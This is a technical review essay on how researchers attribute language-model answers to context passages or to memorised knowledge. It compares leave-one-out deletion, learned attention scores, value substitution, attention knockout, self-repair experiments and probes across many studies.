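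Jevidence's leads in the four classes can average 26 points, its overall lead, only if the first class, where a single unit matters, holds roughly 27% to 43% of the questions. So on most questions, no single marked unit moved the answer's probability by as much as 0.05. In each of the other three classes, leave-one-out's hit rate was at most 66%, because Jevidence led by at least 34 points and its hit rate can't exceed 100%. The pattern was similar but weaker for Jeff-1.1-Large, a version of the same model fine-tuned to choose among options. There, Jevidence led by 1.2 points where one unit matters and by 20 to 30 points elsewhere.

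### Better than its own training data

Jevidence matches human markings better than leave-one-out scores do, which is odd because it was trained only on those scores. For each unit, it takes the attention that the unit receives from the last few positions in the prompt in each attention head (one of the parallel parts of a network layer that compute attention), multiplies these numbers by fixed weights, and adds them up. Cheng and colleagues used 44,747 other questions to choose the weights so that the sums would correlate with the drops in probability from deleting each unit.

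This probably happens because Jevidence has to use the same weights for every question. Suppose that in many training prompts only one page gives a date, like the council history in the library example. Deleting that page produces a large drop, so the heads that attend to it get large weights. In a prompt with two such pages, the same heads may attend to both, and Jevidence then gives both a high score even though deleting either one alone changes almost nothing. It can't learn to score repeated evidence near zero unless the heads attend differently when evidence is repeated.

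This doesn't make it a better measure of reliance. Cheng and colleagues say they want to find information relevant to the question, which they distinguish from information that influenced the model. Human markings are a reasonable standard for that aim, but a method can match them without using the model. On MultiRC, one of the seven datasets, a search formula called BM25, which mostly counts shared words, ranked marked evidence first on 73.2% of questions, compared with 69.1% for leave-one-out with Gemma-4-31B-it.

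When the model doesn't need the document, a near-zero gap for the marked sentence correctly shows that the answer doesn't depend on it, yet the comparison can count this as a miss. Something similar probably happened in a test on financial reports. Cheng and colleagues put a proposed answer into each question and asked the model whether it was right. When they replaced the correct figure in the question with a wrong figure or the letter "x", leave-one-out's hit rate fell, in some cases by 60% or more, while Jevidence's barely changed. A model can reject "x" as a financial figure without reading the report, so leave-one-out's hit rate may have fallen because the model didn't need the evidence.

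Jevidence also found the marked evidence nearly as often when the model's answer was wrong. With Gemma-4-12B-it, its hit rate was 89.9% for correct answers and 85.1% for incorrect ones. This helps someone check an answer, but it leaves unclear whether the model used the right sentence badly or didn't use it at all.

The case that Jevidence reflects reliance is stronger where removing the whole marked set matters but removing any single unit doesn't. In those cases the answer depended on the marked text, and leave-one-out missed this because the dependence was spread over several units. Even so, a high score for one of two identical sentences doesn't establish that the model took the answer from that sentence.

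### Finding every copy

Allchin's artificial prompts make it possible to test a rule for finding all the copies. The rule combines sufficiency with necessity:

1. Show the model each block alone, together with the query. If any block is enough for the right answer, return every block that is.
2. If no block is enough alone, return every block whose removal changes the model's answer.

When two records are identical, each passes the first test, so the rule returns both, whereas leave-one-out would score both near zero. On tasks where one record determines the answer, the rule returned exactly the planted set in 70% to 82% of examples, and the records it returned included enough evidence for the right answer in more than 99%.

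The rule can fail on chains. When Allchin hid every record in a chain except the last, the model often copied the only value left in the prompt. The last record then looked sufficient, although it contained no link to the queried key. In the railway version of the library example, a model given only the page about the station may answer "March 1931" because that is the only date in the prompt. The page would then pass a test of sufficiency, even though nothing in the prompt would connect its date to the library.

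Allchin therefore reversed the order in a second rule, which first keeps up to three blocks whose removal lowers the log-probability of the right answer by at least 0.25 nats. It looks for blocks that are sufficient alone only if no block reaches that threshold. This works because removing a link in a chain usually lowers the log-probability by a nat or more, while removing one of several copies barely changes it. The selected blocks matched the planted evidence in 87% of examples and contained a sufficient set in 92%.

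Allchin reports that this rule doesn't handle chains that contain copies. Suppose two pages give the railway station's date and only the council history connects the station to the library. Removing the council history produces a large gap, so the rule never reaches its second step. It returns the council history and misses both pages with the date.

The copying shortcut may be less common in larger models. On a two-record chain in ordinary language, pretrained Qwen models needed both records to answer, but Yi-1.5-9B could sometimes still answer after Allchin masked the first.

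Nobody plants the copies in real documents, so they have to be found before they can be masked. Yuan and colleagues automated the search with a model that reads images and text. The model writes down the fact in the marked region, looks for other regions that might state it, and checks each one. Masking all the regions it accepted reduced the share of answers that survived from 76–86% to 32–38% on the three smaller models. Masking every annotated copy in the same way would have reduced it to 20–24%. Masking an equal amount of unrelated text had little effect.

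Measured against annotations corrected by a reviewer, the search found only 55% of the pages with a copy, and 68% of the pages it flagged had one. A simpler method, masking every block that contains a key number or phrase, removed more answers but covered three times the area. It also changed the result for 9.5% of correctly answered questions whose fact was not repeated, compared with 3.3% for the checked search.

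### Planting the rule as well as the evidence

Allchin planted facts in prompts, whereas Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, planted rules in a model's training data. They used Laya, a 322-million-parameter encoder that reads the whole input at once and chooses among options the user supplies. Laya doesn't generate text, so their results may not carry over to chat models.

Earlier deletion tests had shown that two decisions the model Laya made with nearly equal confidence depended on single words to very different degrees. Laya classified a Portuguese question about the time difference between California and New York as a time conversion, with probability 0.997. Deleting one word, "horária" (roughly, "of time"), removed nearly all of that probability. Laya also classified a request for notifications about calendar events as a calendar task, with probability 0.9999,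 and deleting any single word left that decision unchanged.

Brom and Weigang added five invented words to Laya's Portuguese training sentences to create cases with a known structure. One word determined a label on its own. Either of two others indicated a second label, and the last two determined a third label only when they appeared together. Laya learned all three rules with at least about 97% accuracy.

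The model didn't always learn the planted rules in the intended form. Brom and Weigang ran it on every combination of words, or of short spans in longer sentences, and calculated how the effects combined. The interchangeable pair behaved as redundant evidence in every test sentence. The pair meant to work only together showed the expected pattern in only 3% to 6% of sentences, because each word alone favoured the label. Even the single decisive word showed its expected pattern in only 35% to 38%. A researcher who plants a rule therefore has to check how the model implements it. They kept only the redundant pair as a reliable test.

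They used that test to compare methods for labelling evidence as unique, redundant, jointly needed or none of these. They rounded the probabilities to two decimals, as some commercial services do. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of actual cases detected, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.901 |
| HEDGE, which groups interacting words | 0.889 |
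| Deletion effect minus effect when added alone | 0.773 |
| Bayesian decomposition into words and pairs | 0.300 |

The Shapley interaction index averages the interaction between two words over different combinations of the other words. The Bayesian method estimates an effect for each word and each pair, with a range of uncertainty. Brom and Weigang suggest, but have not tested, that rounding ruined the Bayesian estimates. When many combinations are recorded as 1.00, the data don't show how far above that level of support each one is, so the estimated interactions become too uncertain to classify. Rounding thus worsens the saturation problem.

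The third method in the table is the easiest to use with passages. It subtracts the gain from adding a passage to an empty context from the leave-one-out gap. With two passages, the difference equals their interaction, so it is negative for the two library pages with the same date and positive for the railway puzzle. The method's F1 of 0.773 is well below the best result, but it needs at most two extra runs per passage, plus one with no context.

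### Should a duplicate get any credit?

The score that Sengupta and colleagues propose for discounting redundant text, called RISE, starts from conditional mutual information:

I(Cᵢ; T | rest) = average of [log p(T | Cᵢ, rest) − log p(T | rest)]

Here Cᵢ is a context unit, T is the model's output, and "rest" is all the other context. RISE divides this quantity by the total for all units. Before that division, the quantity is close to an average leave-one-out gap, except that it averages over the text the missing unit might have contained.

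Like the gap, the RISE formula gives exact copies no credit. This conflicts with the café example, where A gets most of the credit for the left turn and B almost none. To get that result, Sengupta and colleagues would need to choose an order. If A comes first, it gets credit for all the information it provides, and B gets credit only for what it adds. Reversing the order moves the credit to B. When the two statements are identical, their content gives no reason to prefer either order. The listener hearing A first might be a reason to put it first, but the RISE formula doesn't account for that order.

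Sengupta and colleagues also propose a shortcut for selecting context, which has the opposite problem with duplicates. It always keeps the most recent text and scores each older unit by what it adds to that text, ignoring the other older units. Two copies of a useful older passage therefore get the same high score, and the selector may keep both.

Their extension to groups is a better solution. If A and B form one group, the group gets credit for the information that neither the listener nor the model could get elsewhere. This supports the statement that the left turn depended on the repeated advice, without specifying whose advice counted.

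The duplication tests don't show a clear advantage for RISE. In one test on 20 examples, Sengupta and colleagues measured how much each method splits credit between copies. RISE scored 0.50, better than a removal-based method at 0.73 but worse than attention at 0.29. Another set of results gives RISE scores of 0.06 to 0.10 on what appears to be the same measure, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

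A further test used GPT-2 and 30 prompts with overlapping passages. RISE and leave-one-out had the same averages and standard deviations on both measures, as would be expected if RISE's calculation reduced to the ordinary gap in practice. The test provides no evidence that RISE improves on leave-one-out.

### Which copy did the model use?

Planting evidence lets an experimenter control which evidence the model sees. If the library prompt contains two copies of the date and nothing else that reveals it, masking both tests whether the answer depends on the date being in the prompt. Showing one copy at a time tests whether that copy is enough to produce the answer. Neither experiment shows which copy the model used when both were present, a limit that Yuan and colleagues state.

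An experimenter could change one copy to "May 1932" and see which date the model gives. That would show which page the model relies on when the pages disagree, but the disagreement may change how the model uses them. A model that normally takes the first date it finds might compare sources when the dates conflict. The date may also be stored in the model's weights, where the experimenter can't mask it.

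## Experiments that vary what the model already knows

If a model learned in training that the Marlow Street library opened in March 1931, deleting every page that gives the date from the prompt may barely change its answer. Researchers can't easily delete the fact from the weights, but they can add new facts by training the model further. They can also put a false value in the prompt and see whether the model repeats it or gives the value it learned.

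### Teaching a model half of its sources

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller added the facts themselves. They built a dataset called WMDP-Cyber++ from 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity:

1. Fine-tune a model on one collection of documents and hold back a second collection.
2. For each question, search both collections for relevant passages of about 500 tokens, and have GPT-4o rate how relevant each one is.
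3. Keep the three best passages from each collection, so that the model has learned three of the six segments and not seen the other three.
4. Shuffle the segments and have GPT-4o join them into one document, with markers that record where each came from.
5. Score the segments with the original model and with the fine-tuned one.

The models learned from the fine-tuning. With no context, LLaMA 3 8B's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen 3 8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%. "Not seen" means only "not seen during fine-tuning", since the original training data isn't public.

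Trinh and colleagues also compared the four methods from their top-k drop and LDS tests by counting correct answers. They first measured how much the original model's accuracy improved when it had all six segments. A method's *utility* is the share of that improvement that the model keeps when it has only the method's top-ranked segments, which tests sufficiency. Its *removal impact* is the share lost when only those segments are removed, which tests counterfactual dependence. Suppose accuracy is 50% without context and 80% with all six segments. If accuracy is 74% with only the top segment, the method's utility is 24/30, or 0.8. If removing that segment lowers accuracy to 65%, its removal impact is 15/30, or 0.5.

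The segments were quite redundant. On Qwen 3 32B, the segment that AttriBoT ranked first recovered 56% of the improvement on its own, but removing it lost only 7%. TracLLM had the best combined score in seven of the nine comparisons, probably because it also measures what a segment adds by itself. The scores for LLaMA 3 8B look fragile, however. For three of the four methods, every utility and removal impact is a multiple of one eighth, to within rounding. This would happen if the context had added only eight correct answers overall, in which case one question could change a score by 0.125.

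The next test compared each method's ranking of the segments before and after fine-tuning. The agreement score gives most weight to the top ranks and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. Agreement ranged from 0.34, for AttriBoT and TracLLM on Qwen 3 8B, to 0.56, for ContextCite on Qwen 3 32B. Two random orderings of six segments would score about 0.33 on average, so the lowest scores are close to chance.

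Part of the reason may be that the gaps shrank. The scores of the three methods based on log-probabilities shifted downwards after fine-tuning, and when all six gaps are near zero, small differences in wording can change their order. But this can't be the whole explanation. TokenShapley uses internal representations, and its scores changed only slightly overall, yet its rankings still agreed at only 0.42 to 0.46. Fine-tuning on any text might change the rankings somewhat, and training a control model on unrelated documents would show how much.

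### A test that a perfect measure could fail

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores reveal which segments the model had learned. They kept only questions that the original model got wrong without context and the fine-tuned model got right. They then converted each segment's score into a label, "context" or "weights", using rules such as the 1/k threshold for AttriBoT. The highest accuracy was 0.52, from TokenShapley on LLaMA 3 8B, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The AUROCs on the two 8-billion-parameter models, which don't depend on a threshold, were also close to 0.5, so the conversion rules don't explain the low accuracy.

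This shows that the scores can't identify text from the fine-tuning data, but it is weaker evidence that they can't identify where an answer came from. By design, the fine-tuned model could answer every question in this test without any of the segments. In the library example, suppose both the council history and the website give the date, and the model has learned the council history but was never trained on the website. It can then give the date without either page, so deleting the website should have as little effect as deleting the council history.

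If the model answered entirely from its weights, a perfect measure of provenance would label all six segments "weights". That label counts as correct for the three learned segments and wrong for the other three, so the measure would score 0.5.

The labels describe the source of each segment's text rather than the provenance of the answer. The conversion rules also make it hard to say that the context contributed nothing, because they all label the highest-scoring segment "context" whenever its score is positive, however small.

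### Is a low score for a supporting passage a mistake?

Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful score should stay the same after the model learns the fact, because the segment still contributes to the answer. In their example, a passage correctly says that the command df.append() works in version 1 of pandas, a Python library. If the model already knew this, the passage may get a low score and look irrelevant. Software that keeps only high-scoring text could then discard the evidence a user needs to check the answer.

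That is a good reason not to choose citations by their gaps. But the passage in this example supports the answer regardless of the model, while how much the model depends on the passage can change with what it already knows. If Nora memorises the railway timetable, she can find her train without the printed copy, so a measure of how much she needs that copy should fall. A keyword search would rank the six segments identically before and after fine-tuning, and so get perfect agreement, because it never uses the model.

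The choice affects which method looks best. Trinh and colleagues' overall score rewards stable rankings as well as useful segments. On Qwen 3 8B, with the top three segments, TokenShapley scored higher than TracLLM (0.47 against 0.45) because its rankings changed less, although TracLLM's segments improved accuracy more (0.65 against 0.53).

They also want a method to tell whether the model takes a fact from the context or from its weights. A single number per segment can't do this if it must also stay the same when a fact enters the weights. Two numbers could do both, with one measuring how well the segment supports the answer and the other measuring how much the answer depends on the segment.

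Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that a low score is correct when a model produces a statement from what it learned in training, because context attribution should then attribute the statement to no part of the context. They list low scores for supporting sources among ContextCite's "unintuitive behaviors", not its potential failures.

This defence seems right for counterfactual dependence. If the model would have given the same date without the council history, it didn't need the history, and a gap near zero is the correct result. But that gap doesn't show that the model didn't *use* the history, because the model may have copied the date from it even though it could have recalled the date.

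### Replacing a fact instead of deleting it

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tried to separate the two sources by making them disagree. They call the method counterfactual value substitution:

1. Ask a question with five retrieved passages in the prompt, and record the answer.
2. Find a value, such as a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
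3. Replace it everywhere in the passages, including their titles, with a false value. By default, a year moves by 18 to 40.
4. Ask again. If the model reports the false value, label the original answer "context". If it repeats the original value, label it "memory". If it gives neither, discard the case.

In the library example, every "1931" might become "1956". Abbas and colleagues made this kind of substitution for 800 factual questions for each of six models, which left between 417 and 498 labelled answers per model. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of those answers came from memory by this definition.

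They then tested which scores could predict the label. They calculated leave-one-out gaps for the sentence containing the value. They also deleted all the passages and measured the change in entropy at only the disputed token, the one that carries the value. Entropy is high when many tokens share the probability and low when the model is nearly certain of one. A small gap or a small change in entropy should point to memory.

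| Model | Answers from memory | AUROC, leave-one-out | AUROC, disputed token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 0.667 | 0.877 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 0.640 | 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 0.557 | 0.802 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 0.541 | 0.779 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 0.616 | 0.697 |

The mean AUROC is 0.61 for leave-one-out and 0.79 for the disputed token. The results for the smallest model are based on only six answers from memory. Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite only on Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 random deletions per answer, and it scored 0.507, about the same as guessing.

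They suggest that deletion does poorly because it withdraws support from every possible value at once and never forces the model to choose between two of them. But their better signal also comes from deletion. Deleting all the passages and scoring only the disputed token gives the ordinary log-probability gap a mean AUROC of 0.77, almost as good as entropy. Scoring the whole sentence instead gives about 0.67 to 0.70. So a good part of leave-one-out's weakness here comes from deleting one passage at a time and from scoring a dozen or so words unrelated to the date.

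Someone using a detector in practice wouldn't know which token to examine. When Abbas and colleagues scored every number in the answer and used the most suspicious one, the AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668. Answers from memory are also rare, which makes false alarms common. Even at the best setting on any model, only 45% of the flagged answers came from memory.

Citations didn't help identify answers from memory either. On the four largest models, 89–100% of these answers included a citation, about the same as for answers from the context, even though the edited passages no longer contained the value. Software that checks whether a passage supports a statement did no better than chance at finding the answers from memory.

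Wallat and colleagues reported a much higher figure, with up to 57% of citations unfaithful. Abbas and colleagues explain that Wallat's team inserted the model's own statement into a passage that gave no evidence for it, then checked whether the model cited that passage. The 57% figure came from a condition designed to provoke such citations, so it doesn't measure how often they normally occur.

### What the model knew and what it used

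Measurements taken with the passages present barely predict the label, which Abbas and colleagues consider their most robust finding. With the full prompt, the log-probability and entropy at the disputed token had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.58 on the five larger models, and none was clearly different from 0.5. Once a passage states the date, the model is likely to be confident of that date whether or not it already knew it.

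If the full-prompt term of the gap carries no information about the source, any signal must come from the term without the evidence. The results on the five larger models fit this, since subtracting the full-prompt term barely improved the AUROC. Entropy measured without any passages had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.83, and the change in entropy had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.83.

This suggests that the contrast mainly measures whether the model already knew the fact. To check, Abbas and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B the questions without any passages and divided its answers into two groups:

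| Could the model give the value without passages? | Answers | Labelled "memory" | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 220 | 29 (13.2%) | 0.651 |
| No | 205 | 6 (2.9%) | 0.812 |

The model was more than four times as likely to answer from memory when it knew the original value as when it didn't. But it still followed the edited passage in 191 of the 220 cases where it knew the value (about 87%), so knowing a fact is not enough to predict that the model will answer from memory.

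The AUROC was also lowest in the group where a detector is most needed. A detector is less necessary when the model doesn't know a fact, because there is then little doubt about where a correct date came from. The 0.812 for that group rests on only six positive cases. Abbas and colleagues conclude that their signal measures what the model knew and not what it used. Their results support the first part well, but the second depends on whether the substitution label shows what the model used.

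### Does substitution show where the original answer came from?

A conflict between the passages and the model's memory, like a conflict between two pages, may itself change which source the model uses and so make the label wrong. For example, a model that had copied 1931 from the page might answer from memory when the page gives an implausible year, or a model that had recalled 1931 might copy the page's year when it differs.

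The size of the edit gives a direct test. Each model produced its original answers before anyone edited the passages, so their true source can't depend on the edit. But the measured rates do:

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B, "memory" | Qwen2.5-14B, "memory" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate more than triples. Abbas and colleagues accept that "resistance to contradicting evidence" describes the label better than "provenance" does, and they consider the smallest edits the closest approximation to provenance.

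*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) had earlier found the same pattern by editing the documents for 1,294 questions by varying amounts. In one case, GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of a drug was 20 mg. It switched to 45 mg when an edited document gave that dose, but returned to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. The models were also less likely to adopt a document's value when they had given their own answer a high probability.

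That second result makes the AUROCs harder to interpret. If confident models resist contradiction, a signal that measures confidence without the passages will predict the substitution label regardless of how the model used the original prompt. The mean of 0.79 for the disputed token may therefore partly reflect how strongly the model resists contradiction. Likewise, leave-one-out's low AUROC shows that it predicts resistance poorly, which doesn't necessarily mean it fails to find the source.

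Wording can matter more than the size of the edit. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. In a plain question-and-answer format, Qwen3-14B never favoured the capital it had learned. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it favoured the learned capital 95% of the time.

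Repetition and irrelevant text also changed the outcome. When the false capital was stated twice, every Pythia model tested followed the prompt in 85% to 97% of cases. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised that share from 29% to 93% for Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by 38.8 percentage points for one Ministral model. Similar effects can occur with substitution in retrieved passages. Abbas and colleagues found that adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the memory rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 5.4% to 12.6%, but the number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

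A low memory rate can also mean that the model never learned the fact. Fouilhé and colleagues found that GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name the author of any book in the test without context, so they had no memorized answer to give when context was supplied. Part of the rise from 1.2% to 13.3% across the Qwen2.5 models may likewise come from larger models having memorized more dates.

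### Leaks and objections

Substitution works only if it removes every copy of the original value. In their first version, Abbas and colleagues edited the passages' text but not their titles. One passage kept the title "2016 Summer Olympics" while its text said 2029, so a model could read the original year from the title and its answer would be counted as memory. Human annotators exposed the problem when they disagreed with the automatic labels. Editing the titles and excluding questions that contained the original value lowered the rate of answers counted as memory on Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

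Edits were also incomplete in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022). Its editing rules covered only 67% to 86% of the sentences that contained the answer, so the paper reports separate results for passages where every such sentence was edited. A leftover copy may supply the value and also make the model more likely to stick with the answer it remembers. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) found in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* that models were more likely to keep a wrong remembered answer if it also appeared somewhere in the document.

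Some models' answers also included a warning that the evidence looked wrong. Qwen2.5-14B answered a question about when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired with the planted year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, its answer contained the planted value, the value it had learned, and a warning about the source, compared with one case for Qwen2.5-7B.

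Abbas and colleagues count these answers as "context" because they give the planted value. Excluding them would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Three annotators judged a sample of this model's answers, and their majority view matched the automatic label 82.8% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the automatic label was "context" and the annotators chose "memory", mostly because the model had followed the passage while objecting to it, and neither label fits an answer that draws on both sources.

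An answer without an objection can be just as ambiguous. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads a page claiming that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and still answers "no". The model might have ignored the page, or it might have compared the claim with what it knew and rejected it. Under substitution, both would count as memory, even though the model used the page in the second case.

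### Experiments without a planted falsehood

Models may respond differently to real conflicts between memory and context than to invented ones. Kortukov and colleagues took questions that models got wrong from memory and gave them genuine documents containing the right answer. The models kept their remembered answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. This result isn't directly comparable with those of substitution experiments, because a model is probably less confident in a wrong answer than in a right one. But *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) also found that models respond differently to real retrieved evidence than to artificial conflicts, and warned that automatically generated text can distort measurements of how models use context.

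Another option is to remove the stored answer by using a fictitious subject. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs factual documents with fictitious versions, for which the model has no remembered facts that could supply the answer or conflict with the text. On questions whose answers appear in the text and differ between the versions, all nine models did worse with the fictitious documents, six of them significantly. Familiar facts therefore seem to help even when the answer is in the document. They might supply the answer or make the document easier to read, and the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show which.

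Researchers can also force the model to answer from memory by pairing a question it can already answer with an irrelevant paragraph. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) used this method to test classifiers that predict an answer's source. It labels the source more reliably than substitution does because the paragraph contains no competing answer. However, it doesn't cover the ordinary case in which a relevant page and the model's weights both contain the answer.

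## Comparisons with the model's internal computation

A near-zero gap does not show whether the model copied its answer from the page. When the weights are public, researchers can look for copying directly by tracing information through the network from the page to the answer.

### How a date reaches the answer

A language model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the prompt and updates it layer by layer. Only attention moves information from one token's vector to another's. Each attention head gives weights to the current token and all earlier ones. The weights α add up to 1, and the head's output is a weighted sum:

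output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the information that the head takes from token i. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so "1931" in the council history can affect the answer only if attention carries it there. A head at the last position may copy the year directly, or a head in an early layer may copy it to a token between the year and the answer, and a head in a later layer may copy it from there to the last position.

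Attention knockout can cut one of these routes by setting the relevant attention weights to zero while leaving the whole prompt in place. Blocking every later token from attending to the page has much the same effect as deleting the page, but blocking only the last position leaves the indirect routes open.

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, show how much the indirect routes can carry. They compared models' safety verdicts on pairs of prompts that differed in only one word. In one pair, an image of a cliff-edge railing came with the question "Can I stand behind the railing?" or "Can I stand beyond the railing?" Across such pairs, blocking the last position's attention to the differing word preserved at least 92% of the difference in verdict. Each block covered only about an eighth of the layers, so the last position could still have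 copied information directly from the word in other layers. But when the researchers transplanted vectors from one run into the other, they also found that the text after the word carried the verdict in the middle layers.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes blocking attention from the last position to the entire question at every layer. The model still answered, because the tokens in between contained information from the question. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) describes the opposite intervention, in which the last position could still copy a name but the surrounding tokens could not attend to that name. Copying often failed, so direct attention from the last position to the name may not be enough.

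Deleting the page removes every route by which it could affect the answer, so deletion is the better test of whether the answer depends on the page at all. Knockout, which blocks specific connections inside the model, is better for finding which route the information takes. Like deletion, it needs controls, and *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) recommends blocking other kinds of connection in the same layers for comparison.

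### Passages compete for attention

An attention head's weights add up to 1, so attention to one passage leaves less for the others. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied how this competition affects an answer. They put different sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and measured the change in the logit of "Berlin", its score before the model converts scores into probabilities.

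| Sentence placed first | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
| --- | --- |
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The sentence about France contains no information about Germany's capital, but it shows the model what kind of answer to give. Removing it would lower the logit of "Berlin", so the sentence would look like supporting evidence. The sentence about computers lowers that logit without suggesting another capital.

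Kukreja and colleagues traced part of this loss to a few attention heads. The information these heads carried from the irrelevant sentence promoted words related to that sentence but had almost no direct effect on the right answer. The right answer lost support mainly because the heads contributed less from the question.

Blocking a passage reverses this. If a head gives 20% of its attention to a passage, blocking the passage multiplies the head's other weights by 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25. Deleting a page should have a similar effect, so a gap reflects both the loss of the page's content and larger contributions from everything else. If two pages give the library's date, deleting one may make a head attend more to the other.

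### When later components make up for a loss

Researchers also disable parts of the network to see what those parts do. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues did this to a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on an unrelated prompt, a later layer often partly compensated for the change.

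They distinguished a component's *direct effect*, the change in the answer's logit when only that component's output changes, from its *total effect*, which includes the responses of later components. In the middle layers, the total effect was much smaller than the direct effect, even though damage can spread, because later components restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar behaviour for single heads in several model families. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the rest of the network makes up the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from a routine rescaling step, in which the model divides the final vector by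 its length. Removing one contribution usually shortens that vector, so the division amplifies whatever remains.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) describes a clear case of compensation in the small model GPT-2. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help to produce "Mary". The logit for "Mary" is 2.57 higher than the logit for "John", and disabling all three heads changes this difference by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Disabling both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

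Gong and colleagues prove that scoring each component alone in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore disable the main heads first and look for components whose effect then grows. This identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. A researcher could try the same approach on passages by deleting the top-ranked one, scoring the rest again, and seeing which gaps have grown.

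Researchers disagree about whether backups switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later components were already opposing the signal, and that disabling its source only reduces this opposition. They gradually weakened the signal for "true" or "false". The output of a component that switches on should stay flat and then rise, but 68 of the 81 components they tested responded roughly linearly, and 52 of those opposed the signal.

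*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that there may be more than one mechanism. The backup heads responded when the researchers disabled the main heads completely, but hardly at all when they cut only the direct path between the main and backup heads. Another group of heads, which suppress copied words, responded to that cut.

### Does deleting text cause the same repair?

In these experiments the evidence stays in the prompt, so a backup head can copy "Mary" from the same place as the head it replaces. If the evidence is deleted, neither head can copy from it. Backup heads therefore shouldn't keep the gap near zero when the deleted evidence was the only source of the answer. They can preserve the answer only if it also appears elsewhere in the prompt or is stored in the weights.

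Components that oppose an answer suppress it less when the signal for it weakens, whatever the cause. Deleting the council history would therefore remove some support for "1931" and also reduce the suppression of it. The log-probability gap would then be smaller than the direct contribution of the heads that copied the year.

This kind of opposition also seems to be normal in many models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, with no components disabled, each layer tends to cancel part of the previous layer's contribution in five of seven model families.

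The gap measures a total effect, so this isn't an error in it. If later layers would have cancelled half of a page's contribution anyway, the answer never depended on that half. But gaps and internal contributions can therefore differ in size even when both are correct. None of these repair experiments deletes a passage, so how much repair follows a deletion is still unknown.

### Reading the source from internal vectors

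A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's internal vectors. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* trained probes to predict whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory. To get examples with known sources, Brink, Boer and Ulmer started with Wikipedia passages and did the following:

1. Choose a name in a passage, and test in three ways whether the model can produce it without the passage.
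2. If the model knows the name, remove every mention of it, so that the model must answer from memory.
3. If the model doesn't know the name, leave it in the passage and remove a different one, so that both kinds of example contain edits.
4. Add an unfinished sentence that calls for the name, such as "The author of the novel is named", and record the vectors as the model completes it.

This gave about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models. A linear probe on a weighted average of the layers' vectors from the first generated token reached an F1 of 0.91 to 0.92, averaged over the two classes.

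The researchers then tried questions that the model could answer from memory, with a paragraph that also contained the answer. The probe classified 87.1% of these cases as "context", close to the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B followed edited passages over its own memory in Abbas and colleagues' test. If the probe is right, many inputs supply the answer even though removing them produces only a small gap, so a removal test could miss them.

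However, the probe may be detecting only whether the prompt contains the answer, not where the model got it. In its training data, the name was always in the passage for "context" examples and never in it for "memory" examples. A probe that learned this difference would classify most cases with two sources as "context", whichever source the model used.

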